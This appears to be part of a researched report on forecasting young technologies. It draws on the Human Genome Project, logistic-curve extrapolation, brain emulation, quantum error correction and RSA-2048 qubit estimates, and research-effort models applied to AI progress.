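People who expect exponential progress often cite the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. In akkartik's (2007) version, the project had mapped about one per cent after nine years, which looked like failure to "linear thinkers", but it finished early. Ray Kurzweil puts the one per cent mark at seven years. A project that is one per cent complete will finish if the completed share doubles seven times.

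The nine-year version is wrong. In September 1999, almost exactly nine years after the project started, Francis Collins, who led the American part, reported in *The Sequence of the Human Genome* that the public database held 821 million letters, of which 428.6 million were in finished form (Collins 1999). That is 27 per cent of the genome, or 14 per cent if only finished sequence counts. An independent tally in Strategic Genomics' *Methods* supports the order of magnitude. It subtracted stretches that laboratories had sequenced twice and counted 571 million finished letters in March 2000, or 19 per cent.

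Maher's *A Flood in Genomics* reports that by late 2001, 55 per cent of the genome was finished and another 42 per cent was in draft. The finished share had been 14 per cent about 26 months earlier, so it had doubled roughly every 13 months. The slow start before then was partly planned. NHGRI, the American government's genome institute, explained in 1998 that laboratories had only recently begun sequencing human DNA in bulk, once better technology and lower costs had made it feasible. Most of the earlier work went into maps, methods and simpler organisms, so a count of the letters of human DNA sequenced did not reflect most of it.

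The speedup was also deliberate. In *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Russo reports that Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main sequencing centres, recalled producing "a disappointing 10 percent" by 1998 and then having to expand greatly. Collins credited new sequencing machines, automation and a reorganisation that divided the genome among 16 centres. The planners could forecast the result fairly well. *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, moved the completion date from 2005 to the end of 2003, and the consortium declared the work complete in April 2003.

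Even then, the sequence was not complete. NHGRI (2003) said that it covered about 99 per cent of the regions that contain genes, and that the technology of the time could not fill the remaining gaps. Much of the missing DNA consists of long repeats, which are hard to put in order from short fragments. According to NHGRI (2021), researchers spent two decades learning to read stretches of more than 100,000 letters, up from about 500, before they could fill in the last 8 per cent of the genome. Someone who had extended the doubling from 2001 would have expected the whole genome within a year.

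The project therefore shows that constant-pace forecasts can fail, but it is a poor model for AI. Its planners knew that the genome had about 3 billion letters, so "14 per cent finished" had a definite meaning. Nobody knows how much progress human-level AI requires, so Hanson's experts had to guess the total before they could estimate what fraction was complete.

### Reading an S-curve from its beginning

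Kurzweil and his critics agree that a single technology eventually levels off. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time at which performance reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula is almost the same as

x(t) ≈ K e^(−r t₀) × e^(rt)

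Early growth on a logistic curve is approximately exponential. Early measurements reveal the growth rate r and the product K e^(−r t₀), but not the ceiling K by itself. A technology with twice the ceiling and a correspondingly later midpoint t₀ produces nearly the same early data.

The S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a fraction equal to x/K. At 1 per cent of the ceiling it is 1 per cent lower, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 10 per cent lower. If measurements are accurate only to within 10 per cent, a forecaster will struggle to see any bend until the technology has covered at least a tenth of the way to its ceiling. For example, take three technologies that start at about 1 point and at first double every two years:

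| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 929 | 91 |

After six years the scores are within 8 per cent of each other, but after 20 years the highest is 11 times the lowest. More data improves the forecast only slowly. In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted S-curves to thousands of simulated datasets. Their rule of thumb is that a forecaster can estimate the ceiling to within about 20 per cent once the data cover half the curve and each measurement is accurate to 10 per cent.

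In *The Perils of Extrapolation*, Frase (2011) borrows an argument from the novelist Charles Stross, who observed that people around 1950 expected travel to keep getting faster because top speeds had been climbing steeply. Speeds levelled off, and the large gains came in computing, which hardly anyone had been watching. Frase used this example against the journalist Kevin Drum's 2011 prediction that AI would go from 10 to 100 per cent of a human brain and seem to come from nowhere. Frase was right that Drum could not know whether the growth in computing power would continue, but he was equally unable to know that it would level off, as he guessed.

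An early stage is therefore a reason to widen the forecast, putting more probability on both a short wait and a very long one. It does not justify moving the whole forecast later.

### Progress before anything is on sale

A technology can improve rapidly before it becomes a commercial product. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee (2015) found 13 technologies, including organic transistors, whose cost or performance improved quickly while nobody was making them for sale. The gains came from deliberate research that created new materials, changed how laboratories made the devices, or made their features smaller. These findings contradict some people's expectation that a technology at this early stage will improve rapidly only once factories start learning from production.

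This disproves the claim that a technology must reach the market before it can improve quickly. It doesn't show how often technologies improve quickly before then, because Funk and Magee looked for cases of rapid improvement. Nor does it mean that products soon followed, since a laboratory device can improve tenfold and still be too unreliable or expensive to sell.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives more weight to this last stage. Brooks (2017) begins with Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS. The American military began launching the satellites in 1978 to guide bombs, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. GPS now helps keep electrical grids synchronised and determine which seeds farm machines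 plant where.

Amara's law is hard to use in a forecast because it does not specify how long the short run lasts. Brooks acknowledges this, and relies mainly on other arguments to conclude that AI would take far longer than most people thought. In one, about what he calls "exponentialism", he lists three reasons an exponential trend may not continue: it reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or it was never exponential in the first place.

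Brooks's example of the second is the iPod, Apple's music player. For about $400, a buyer got 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003 and twice as much each year, reaching 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The trend had stopped once a player could hold anyone's whole music collection.

Brooks put AI in the third group. He called deep learning's success an isolated event that took 30 years to prepare and that nobody predicted, and argued that no law determines how often such events occur. That was a fair reading in 2017, before researchers had published scaling laws for language models or measured time horizons. It is much weaker now that performance has risen fairly regularly with compute for years. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first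 programming course, which stopped being true within a few years.

He was more accurate about deployment. In 1987 a German team's computer drove a van 20 kilometres along a motorway, but 30 years later no company had put self-driving cars into general service. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers, though only in some cities. Even a technology that eventually succeeds can take decades to go from a working demonstration to everyday use, so forecasters have to specify which of the two they are predicting.

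### A known route to something useful

In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans observes that many important inventions began as expensive toys that barely worked, but so did many that never became anything more. Calling a technology a toy therefore doesn't help predict its future, and neither does replying that people always say that. Evans proposes asking what would have to change for the technology to become more than a toy. To answer, a forecaster needs a theory of why it will or won't improve.

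Evans compares the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 with the Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket pack of the early 1960s. The aeroplane could fly only about 200 metres, but nothing prevented builders from improving it, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel per second. A half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes of fuel, more than anyone could carry. Evans says engineers could already do this calculation in 1962.

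The test works best for ruling out a particular design. Packs with small jet engines have since flown for several minutes, because a jet takes its oxygen from the air while a rocket has to carry everything it burns. It is harder to confirm in advance that a route to improvement will work. Evans thinks the way to improve the aeroplane was obvious, but many well-informed people in 1903 did not see it, and Leonardo presumably thought he had a route too.

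Evans also describes cases between these extremes. Sometimes the best route is to work on something else and wait. Anyone could have worked out in the early 1990s that cheaper chips would eventually make pocket computers useful, but working on them directly was not the best way to get there. Sometimes a piece is missing and nobody knows when it will be found. Hiram Maxim, who tried to build an aeroplane in the late nineteenth century, thought he had solved everything except the engine, since steam engines were too heavy for their power. Other people's work then produced the petrol engine. Sometimes a route stops short of the goal. Evans feared this had happened with self-driving cars, where the last 10 per cent might take 90 per cent of the effort.

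Amodei and LeCun would classify language models differently. Amodei sees a workable approach with measured progress, while LeCun thinks the approach will fall short and that he is building the missing piece, the equivalent of what Maxim had to wait for. Applying the test doesn't settle which of them is right, but it does require each to say what still has to change, whereas someone can say "AI is in its infancy" without specifying that.

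### Famous mistakes on both sides

Arguments about young technologies often become exchanges of anecdotes. Optimists cite Wilbur Wright, who said in a 1908 speech in Paris that he had predicted in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He said the mistake had made him distrust his own forecasts ever since. The brothers' gliders had produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures. In the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of many wing shapes and removed this obstacle within months. Wilbur knew the problem of flight as well as anyone, but he could not tell how long it would take to solve.

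The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a different kind of mistake when he dismissed a goal because the method he knew couldn't reach it. In September 1933 *The Times* reported his opinion that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists were then firing particles at atoms and nearly always missing, and he was right that this method would use more energy than it released. But the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 opened another route, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

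Pessimists can reply by citing fusion power. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. The early data supported him. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the main measure of performance, which combines the fuel's density, its temperature and how long the reactor retains heat, doubled roughly every two years. Then progress slowed because the next step required a far larger machine. The international ITER project, which is building that machine, announced in 2024 that its main fusion experiments would not begin until 2039. A forecaster in 1990 could have extrapolated from a strong exponential trend and still been wrong by decades.

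Bubble memory failed instead because of competition. It stores data in tiny magnetised regions that move through a thin film, and Bell Labs developed it in the late 1960s as a possible replacement for disks. Texas Instruments and Intel were selling it by the end of the 1970s, so it was not held up at an early stage for decades, as fusion was. But hard disks and ordinary memory chips were getting cheaper faster, and most manufacturers gave up on bubble memory in the 1980s.

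Neither list is evidence about how often young technologies succeed, because people compile both after the outcome is known. As with Yudkowsky's examples, people seldom quote sceptics who were right, and few remember optimistic remarks about inventions that worked. Evans quotes Carl Sagan's joke that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. The list of disappointments is also biased because it includes unfinished projects, such as fusion, that may yet succeed.

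A forecaster can't learn anything from dismissals without knowing how often people dismissed inventions that later succeeded and how often they dismissed those that failed. If people dismissed 60 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures, each dismissal would be mild evidence of failure, reducing the odds of success by a third, and there would still be plenty of famous mistakes to quote. If the two rates were equal, dismissals would carry no information. Complete lists of forecasts made in advance, like the one by Kahn and Wiener that Albright scored, avoid this problem. But they mostly record what forecasters expected to happen, so they are more useful for checking optimistic forecasts than pessimistic ones.

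### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008):

1. A microscope scans a preserved brain in enough detail to show every neuron and connection.
2. Software turns the images into a model of how each part behaves.
3. A computer runs the model, connected to a real or simulated body.

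They argued that emulation needs little new theory of how minds work, because someone can copy a machine part by part without understanding the whole, though it does require detailed knowledge of the parts. In this report's terms, they presented emulation as foreseeable engineering, and they thought it was easier to judge how far off it was than to judge the same for other kinds of AI.

Computing power has grown roughly as hoped. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 10^18 FLOP per second if a simple model of each neuron is good enough, and about 10^22 if the model has to include the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail. A supercomputer first reached 10^18 on a standard test in 2022.

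Scanning has also advanced. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing around 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. That volume is roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain.

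The forecast from these maps depends almost entirely on the assumed pace. The fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and the human brain, with about 86 billion, has about 600,000 times as many as the fly. If the largest complete map kept gaining neurons at its average yearly rate from 1986 to 2024, a human map would take more than 20 million years. If it kept doubling every 4.3 years, its average over that period, a human map would arrive around 2107. Two data points are far too few to show which growth pattern is right, and neither forecast includes time for the middle step, turning a map into a working model.

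That step has delayed even the simulation of the worm. Brooks reported in 2017 that OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal from its parts, was not yet halfway to its goal, although biologists had had the wiring map for about thirty years. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, and it doesn't always show whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. Francesco Randi and colleagues measured some of this directly in 2023 by activating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance, outside the mapped connections.

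The fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of its brain from the wiring map, using the same simple rule for every neuron. When they activated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding. But the model left out learning and hormones, and it reproduced only a few reflexes. Nobody has yet demonstrated an emulation that reproduces any animal's full range of behaviour, even the worm's.

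By Evans's test, there is a known route to better scans, through faster microscopes and better software for tracing neurons. Image-recognition programs did most of the tracing for FlyWire, but people still spent about 33 person-years correcting it, so better AI would reduce that work. The route from scan to working model is less clear. It may need only many more measurements like Randi's, or it may need a discovery about which details of a neuron matter. In the interview where he gave his date of 2150, Hanson guessed that emulation was slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. Emulation had a list of the steps it would need and language models had nothing comparable, but language models have since progressed much faster.

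## Quantum computing as a test of early forecasts

Quantum computing allows a fairer test of early forecasts than human-level AI, because researchers can state one of its goals in numbers. That goal is to break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme, by finding the two prime factors of a number 2,048 binary digits long. No known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for a quantum computer, and researchers have since tried to estimate how big that computer must be and when somebody will build it.

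Breaking RSA-2048 would expose a great deal of private communication, but it would not make quantum computing transformative. It is a useful test case because both the machines and the estimated requirement for breaking it have changed since the early forecasts, so we can see how much of the progress came from engineering and how much from new ideas.

### Qubits and the error threshold

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical object, such as an atom or a small superconducting circuit, that can be in a combination of two states. A full description of 300 qubits can take 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But measuring the qubits gives only a single string of 0s and 1s. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations, called gates, that makes the wrong answers tend to cancel out before the measurement.

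Stray heat or a slightly wrong control signal can change a qubit's state. The best machines with many qubits make an error in about one of every 1,000 two-qubit gates, but breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of error-free operations. Engineers therefore spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks whether neighbouring qubits agree, which shows where an error probably occurred without disturbing the stored information. It cannot make spare copies of the qubit and take a majority vote, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

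The best-studied method, the surface code, arranges the qubits in a square grid. A code of distance d uses d² qubits to hold the information and d² − 1 to check it, or 2d² − 1 in all. It takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors in unlucky places to corrupt the logical qubit, which becomes less likely as d grows. But a bigger grid also has more places for errors to occur. The balance between the two effects is approximately

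ε_d ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

- ε_d is the error rate of the logical qubit.
- p is the error rate of the physical qubits.
- p_th is the threshold.

If p is above the threshold p_th, adding qubits makes the logical qubit worse. If p is below it, each increase of two in the distance divides the logical error by p_th/p. That factor is two when p is half the threshold and ten when p is a tenth of it. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) estimates from simulations that the threshold is between about 0.5 and 1.14 per cent per gate, depending on the hardware assumptions.

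### What Google's Willow chip measured

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) reported that enlarging a surface code on Willow, a 105-qubit chip, clearly reduced its errors. The error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two. At distance 7, the logical qubit had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. A cycle is one round of checks and takes about a millionth of a second. On Google's previous chip, going from distance 3 to distance 5 had reduced the error rate by only about 4 per cent.

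Long calculations need far lower error rates. To reach 10^-12 per cycle, for example, the error at distance 7 has to fall by a factor of about 1.4 billion. If each increase of 2 in distance divides the error by 2.14, that takes 28 increases, which brings the distance to 63.

| Improvement per step | Distance needed | Physical qubits for one logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.14, as measured | 63 | 7,937 |
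| 10, starting from the same error at distance 7 | 27 | 1,457 |
| 10, with a lower error at distance 7 too | 21 | 881 |

The last row is the most realistic for a factor of ten, because better gates would also reduce the error at distance 7. Cutting physical errors to just over a fifth of their present level would therefore make each logical qubit one-ninth the size.

These figures assume that the formula holds far beyond the range Google tested. To look for problems, the team ran a repetition code, a simpler code that guards against only one type of error at a time, at distances of up to 29. The error stopped falling at around 10^-10 because about once an hour, for unknown reasons, roughly 30 neighbouring qubits were disturbed at once. High-energy impacts had caused bursts of errors about every ten seconds on an earlier chip, and a change to the circuits mostly solved that problem. The new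 bursts may be just as fixable, but until someone fixes them, no code distance will bring the error down to 10^-12. Nobody could have allowed for these bursts in a schedule, just as nobody could have allowed for the radioactive packaging of early memory chips.

### Why the factoring record has hardly moved

Many people judge quantum computers by the largest number they have factored, and by that measure there has been almost no progress since 2001. Shor's method factors 15 by taking a smaller number, such as 2, and dividing its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and they repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and some starting choices fail. The quantum computer is needed only to find the length of the pattern, which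 ordinary computers cannot do quickly for very large numbers.

Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, compared the circuits for 15 and 21. Craig Gidney, who works on quantum algorithms at Google, counted entangling gates, the operations that link two qubits. He found 21 in the circuit that factored 15 in 2001 and 2,405 in a circuit for 21, which is 115 times as many. (The parts he lists for the first circuit add up to 18, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

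Most of the circuit's gates go into a series of multiplications. To factor 15, the circuit multiplies by 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. It can skip the six multiplications by 1, and the first multiplication needs almost no gates because the starting number is known. Multiplying by 4 also takes unusually few gates, because 15 is one less than a power of two, so the circuit only has to rearrange binary digits. For 21, there are ten multipliers, starting with 2, 4, 16, 4 and 16. Only the first takes few gates. Each of the other nine takes 41 Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations that each take about six entangling gates to build.

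If each entangling gate failed independently 1 per cent of the time, the circuit for factoring 15 would run without an error in 81 per cent of attempts, and the circuit for 21 would almost never do so. If gates failed 0.1 per cent of the time, the figures would be 98 per cent and 9 per cent. Engineers could therefore cut the error rate tenfold without raising the record for the largest number factored. Gidney thinks factoring 21 will probably have to wait for error correction, which could multiply the number of qubits needed by another hundred.

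Once error correction works at a large scale, the record could move quickly. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) propose an intermediate test, a code-breaking problem that ordinary computers can already solve. They estimate that it would take about 6,700 cat qubits, and that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 22,600, less than four times as many.

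Sceptics reply that a field that chooses its own measures can always report progress. In *Measuring Quantum Progress* (2023), Lance Fortnow argued for factoring as the measure because anyone can understand the task and check the answer, whereas the artificial problems used to show a quantum advantage are hard to verify and have little practical value. He took 21 as the largest number factored by a quantum computer. In a 2025 parody, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus matched published quantum factoring records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. This was possible because the quantum experimenters had chosen or prepared numbers that took almost no computation to factor.

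Gidney largely agrees about those claims. He does not count the reported factorings of 21 either because, as far as he knows, the people who designed the circuits used information equivalent to knowing the factors. So the parody is good evidence that published factoring records are worthless as a sign of progress, but it is not evidence about whether error correction has improved.

A reader of Fortnow's blog defended intermediate measures by citing one used in fusion research. Progress on that measure slowed before anyone had built a power station, so the comparison is less reassuring than the reader intended. Quantum researchers do have a formula that connects their intermediate measure to the goal, and Willow's results fit it. But the unexplained error bursts show that the formula could still fail at the error rates the goal requires.

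### A forecast from 2020

*Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) is one of the few forecasts in this field based on measured trends. Jaime Sevilla, who later studied the limits on AI scaling at Epoch AI, and the physicist Jess Riedel collected the specifications of quantum computers built between 2003 and early 2020. They based their main forecast on 39 data points on superconducting machines from 2007 onwards.

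They needed a single score for machines that differed in both size and accuracy, so they invented the generalized logical qubit. It is the number of physical qubits divided by the number that one very reliable logical qubit would require, which they estimated as

[4 log(√10 p/p_L)/log(p_th/p) + 1]²

Here p is the error rate of two-qubit gates, p_th is a threshold of 1 per cent, and p_L is the logical error rate they required, 10^-18. With a gate error of 0.1 per cent, the two base-10 logarithms are 15.5 and 1, so a logical qubit takes 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. A machine with fewer physical qubits scores below 1. They defined proof-of-concept fault tolerance as a score of 1 and the ability to break RSA-2048 as a score of 4,100. At the same gate error, breaking RSA-2048 would take about 16 million physical qubits.

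Sevilla and Riedel then assumed that the records for qubit numbers and for gate errors would both keep improving exponentially. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times on random resamples of their data to see how much the dates varied:

| Milestone | 5% chance by | Median | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

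The paper's conclusion gives 2024 instead of 2026 for the first date, apparently by mistake. The experts in a 2019 survey by Marco Piani and Michele Mosca were more optimistic, and half thought it likely that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2035.

Nobody reached the first milestone, as the forecasters defined it, before 2026. In March 2026, Cain, Xu and colleagues reported in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* that the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits, and that the largest error-corrected experiments with atoms had used up to 500. Even with a gate error of 0.1 per cent, 500 qubits would score 0.13. Willow's gate error is about 0.33 per cent, which gives it a score of roughly 0.006, almost the same as the best superconducting machine of 2019 in Sevilla and Riedel's data. That comparison probably understates Willow's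 improvement over the 2019 machine, because Sevilla and Riedel had to rely on whichever error figures researchers chose to publish.

The forecast was therefore correct, but this is weak evidence for the method, because anyone who gave the milestone a 30 per cent chance could also claim to have been right. The forecast's success also depends heavily on the definition of "proof-of-concept fault tolerance". Researchers had arguably shown this by then in the ordinary sense of the phrase, since Cain and colleagues describe atomic experiments that performed every type of operation a general-purpose machine needs, with errors below the threshold. Someone who read only the headline of the 2020 forecast might therefore reasonably call it wrong.

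Sevilla and Riedel acknowledged that they had little data. In a typical resample, only 11 machines set a record for qubit numbers and six for gate errors, so a forecast to 2058 depended on a handful of points. They cited Grace's study of discontinuities as a reason to doubt the model. They also described their assumptions as optimistic, because they used only the best machines, ignored the difficulty of connecting qubits and assumed that exponential progress would last. These caveats all concern the speed of hardware progress. Their forecast also held fixed the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048, and that estimate has since changed more than any other part of the forecast.

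### How new ideas reduced the requirement

Many physicists doubted that anyone could control qubits precisely enough to compute with them, until theorists invented quantum error correction in 1995 and proved a year later that it works if error rates stay below a threshold. These ideas were breakthroughs in the strict sense, because long quantum calculations would have been hopeless without them. But the early schemes that linked only neighbouring qubits had thresholds of 0.001 per cent or lower, according to *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010). The surface code raised this to about 0.75 per cent. Present gates have error rates of 0.1 per cent or more, which is too high for the older schemes.

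Later ideas reduced the size of the machine needed to break RSA-2048. In 2010, estimates were around a billion physical qubits. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå published a design that would take eight hours with 20 million, and in 2025 Gidney published one that would take under a week with fewer than one million. Both designs assume the same hardware: a flat grid of qubits connected to their neighbours, gate errors of 0.1 per cent and a cycle of one microsecond. The twentyfold reduction therefore came entirely from better methods.

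The reduction in physical qubits came about equally from using fewer logical qubits and from using fewer physical qubits for each logical one. The number of logical qubits fell by a factor of 4.4, from roughly 6,200 in the 2019 algorithm to about 1,400 in the 2025 version. Much of this came from a method that Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher had developed for doing the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces. The average number of physical qubits per logical qubit fell by a factor of about 4.5, from around 3,200 to 700, mainly because of denser storage and more efficient ways to prepare the special states that some gates consume. The split is rough because a longer calculation also needs better protection against errors.

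The estimates published in 2026 are lower still, but they require different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gidney's algorithm and replaces the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. It assumes the same gate errors and cycle time and estimates that fewer than 100,000 qubits are needed, so the tenfold reduction comes mostly from the codes. However, each qubit has to connect to more qubits, some of them further away.

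Cain's team applied codes of the same family to atoms, which lasers can move next to one another. Their smallest designs for breaking RSA-2048 use 11,000 to 14,000 qubits but would probably take years, while one with about 102,000 qubits could finish in 97 days. They assumed a cycle of one millisecond, though cycles in recent experiments took several. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) proposes a larger machine, partly because working out the errors in qLDPC codes currently takes 30 to 100 milliseconds.

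Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, assumed a different kind of qubit, the cat qubit. This superconducting circuit is designed to flip very rarely between 0 and 1, which leaves mainly one type of error to correct. Their figure of 22,593 qubits requires a flip only about once in 100 years. With a flip every hour, the machine would need about 45,000. Even their intermediate test requires two months between flips, which they say is far longer than anything measured so far.

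| Design | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| Surface code, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | about 3 |
| Moving atoms, 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 0.07 |

The last column multiplies the size of the machine by its running time. That product may hardly have changed between 2019 and 2025, so much of the benefit of the new methods was that a smaller machine could do the job by running longer. That is still a large gain if the hard part is building a big machine.

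In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) doubt that the smallest designs will be the easiest to build. The Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others, and nobody has yet simulated its codes extensively or found an efficient way to decode them. They think a larger machine with simpler connections is probably more feasible. They work at Google, which builds machines with simpler connections, but their objection is sound. A design that needs fewer but better qubits moves part of the problem from theory back to engineering.

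### What engineering and ideas each contributed

The fairest comparison uses one kind of machine. In 2019, the best design required 20 million qubits, about 380,000 times as many as the 53 on Google's leading chip. The 2025 design required about 9,500 times as many as the 105 on Willow. The ratio fell 40-fold, with larger chips contributing a factor of two and better methods a factor of 20.

Qubit counts understate what the engineers achieved because they leave out accuracy. Until Google's error rates fell below the error-correction threshold, adding qubits would not have helped. Engineers working with atoms also advanced faster than Google's chips suggest, going from the first programmable circuits in 2022 to error-corrected experiments with hundreds of qubits within a few years. The 40-fold reduction from Gidney's figure to the cat-qubit design depends mostly on better cat qubits, which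 engineers still have to make. The qLDPC codes account for a factor of about two, since the design would need 49,649 qubits without them.

A forecaster in 2019 could not have described the arithmetic that Chevignard's group would invent, but could have noticed that the requirement had fallen from about a billion qubits to 20 million in nine years, halving roughly every 19 months. Extending that rate to 2025 gives about 1.5 million, close to Gidney's result. This is only weak evidence that unforeseeable ideas can add up to a usable trend, because the trend rests on two points and the first is a round number. The requirement also cannot keep halving, since present algorithms would need about 1,400 qubits even if the physical qubits were perfect.

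Including that trend would have made the dates in the 2020 forecast much earlier. If the number of usable qubits doubled every two years, reducing the requirement from 16 million to one million would bring every date forward by eight years, moving the 5 per cent date for breaking RSA-2048 from 2039 to about 2031. Slower hardware progress than Sevilla and Riedel assumed would push the dates back, and Willow's low score on their index suggests that this may be happening.

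Forecasters may soon have less published information to use. Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the elliptic-curve encryption that protects Bitcoin, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate. They withheld the circuits so that criminals could not use them, and instead published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. If other groups withhold their qubit estimates as well as their methods, the number of qubits needed could fall for years while the published estimates stay the same.

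## Whether more research effort buys discoveries on schedule

The number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell because theorists kept finding better methods. If twice as many theorists would have found those methods in half the time, a forecaster could assume that more funding brings discoveries sooner, and the need for a breakthrough would matter less to the forecast date.

Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine years for a discovery as large as the Transformer. If that assumes today's level of research effort, ten times the effort would cut the median to 11 months, and effort that doubled every year would cut it to just under three years. But ten times as many researchers rarely find ten times as much, because many of them try the same things. If the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of effort, ten times the effort would cut the median wait to 2.8 years.

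### A model of idea production

Economists usually describe the link between effort and discovery with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In their notation,

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

- A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of AI methods.
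- L is research effort.
- λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage growth. If β is positive, steady growth requires more and more effort.

If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and progress would speed up without any extra effort.

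### What it cost to keep Moore's law going

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much harder it has become to find new ideas. For chips, they divided companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year while the rate of progress stayed the same, so the progress each researcher produced fell by about 6.5 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years.

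At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If λ is 1, β is about 0.19, so each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by about 14 per cent. The formula implies that if companies had kept research at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have doubled only ten times by 2014, and chips would have reached roughly the density they had in 1991.

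Scott Alexander had no figures like these when he assumed that growing numbers of researchers offset the growing difficulty of discovery. In chips, the added researchers did offset it for four decades, but only because companies kept paying for more of them. All that research also went into improving a device that engineers already had, so it can't be used to estimate how much effort it would have taken to invent the transistor in 1900.

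### Whether AI could supply the effort

The number of AI systems at work can grow much faster than the number of trained scientists. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) base their forecast on this difference in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. This growth hardly affects the combined total while AI's share is small, but once that share rivals the human one, the total grows at close to AI's rate. They think this would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

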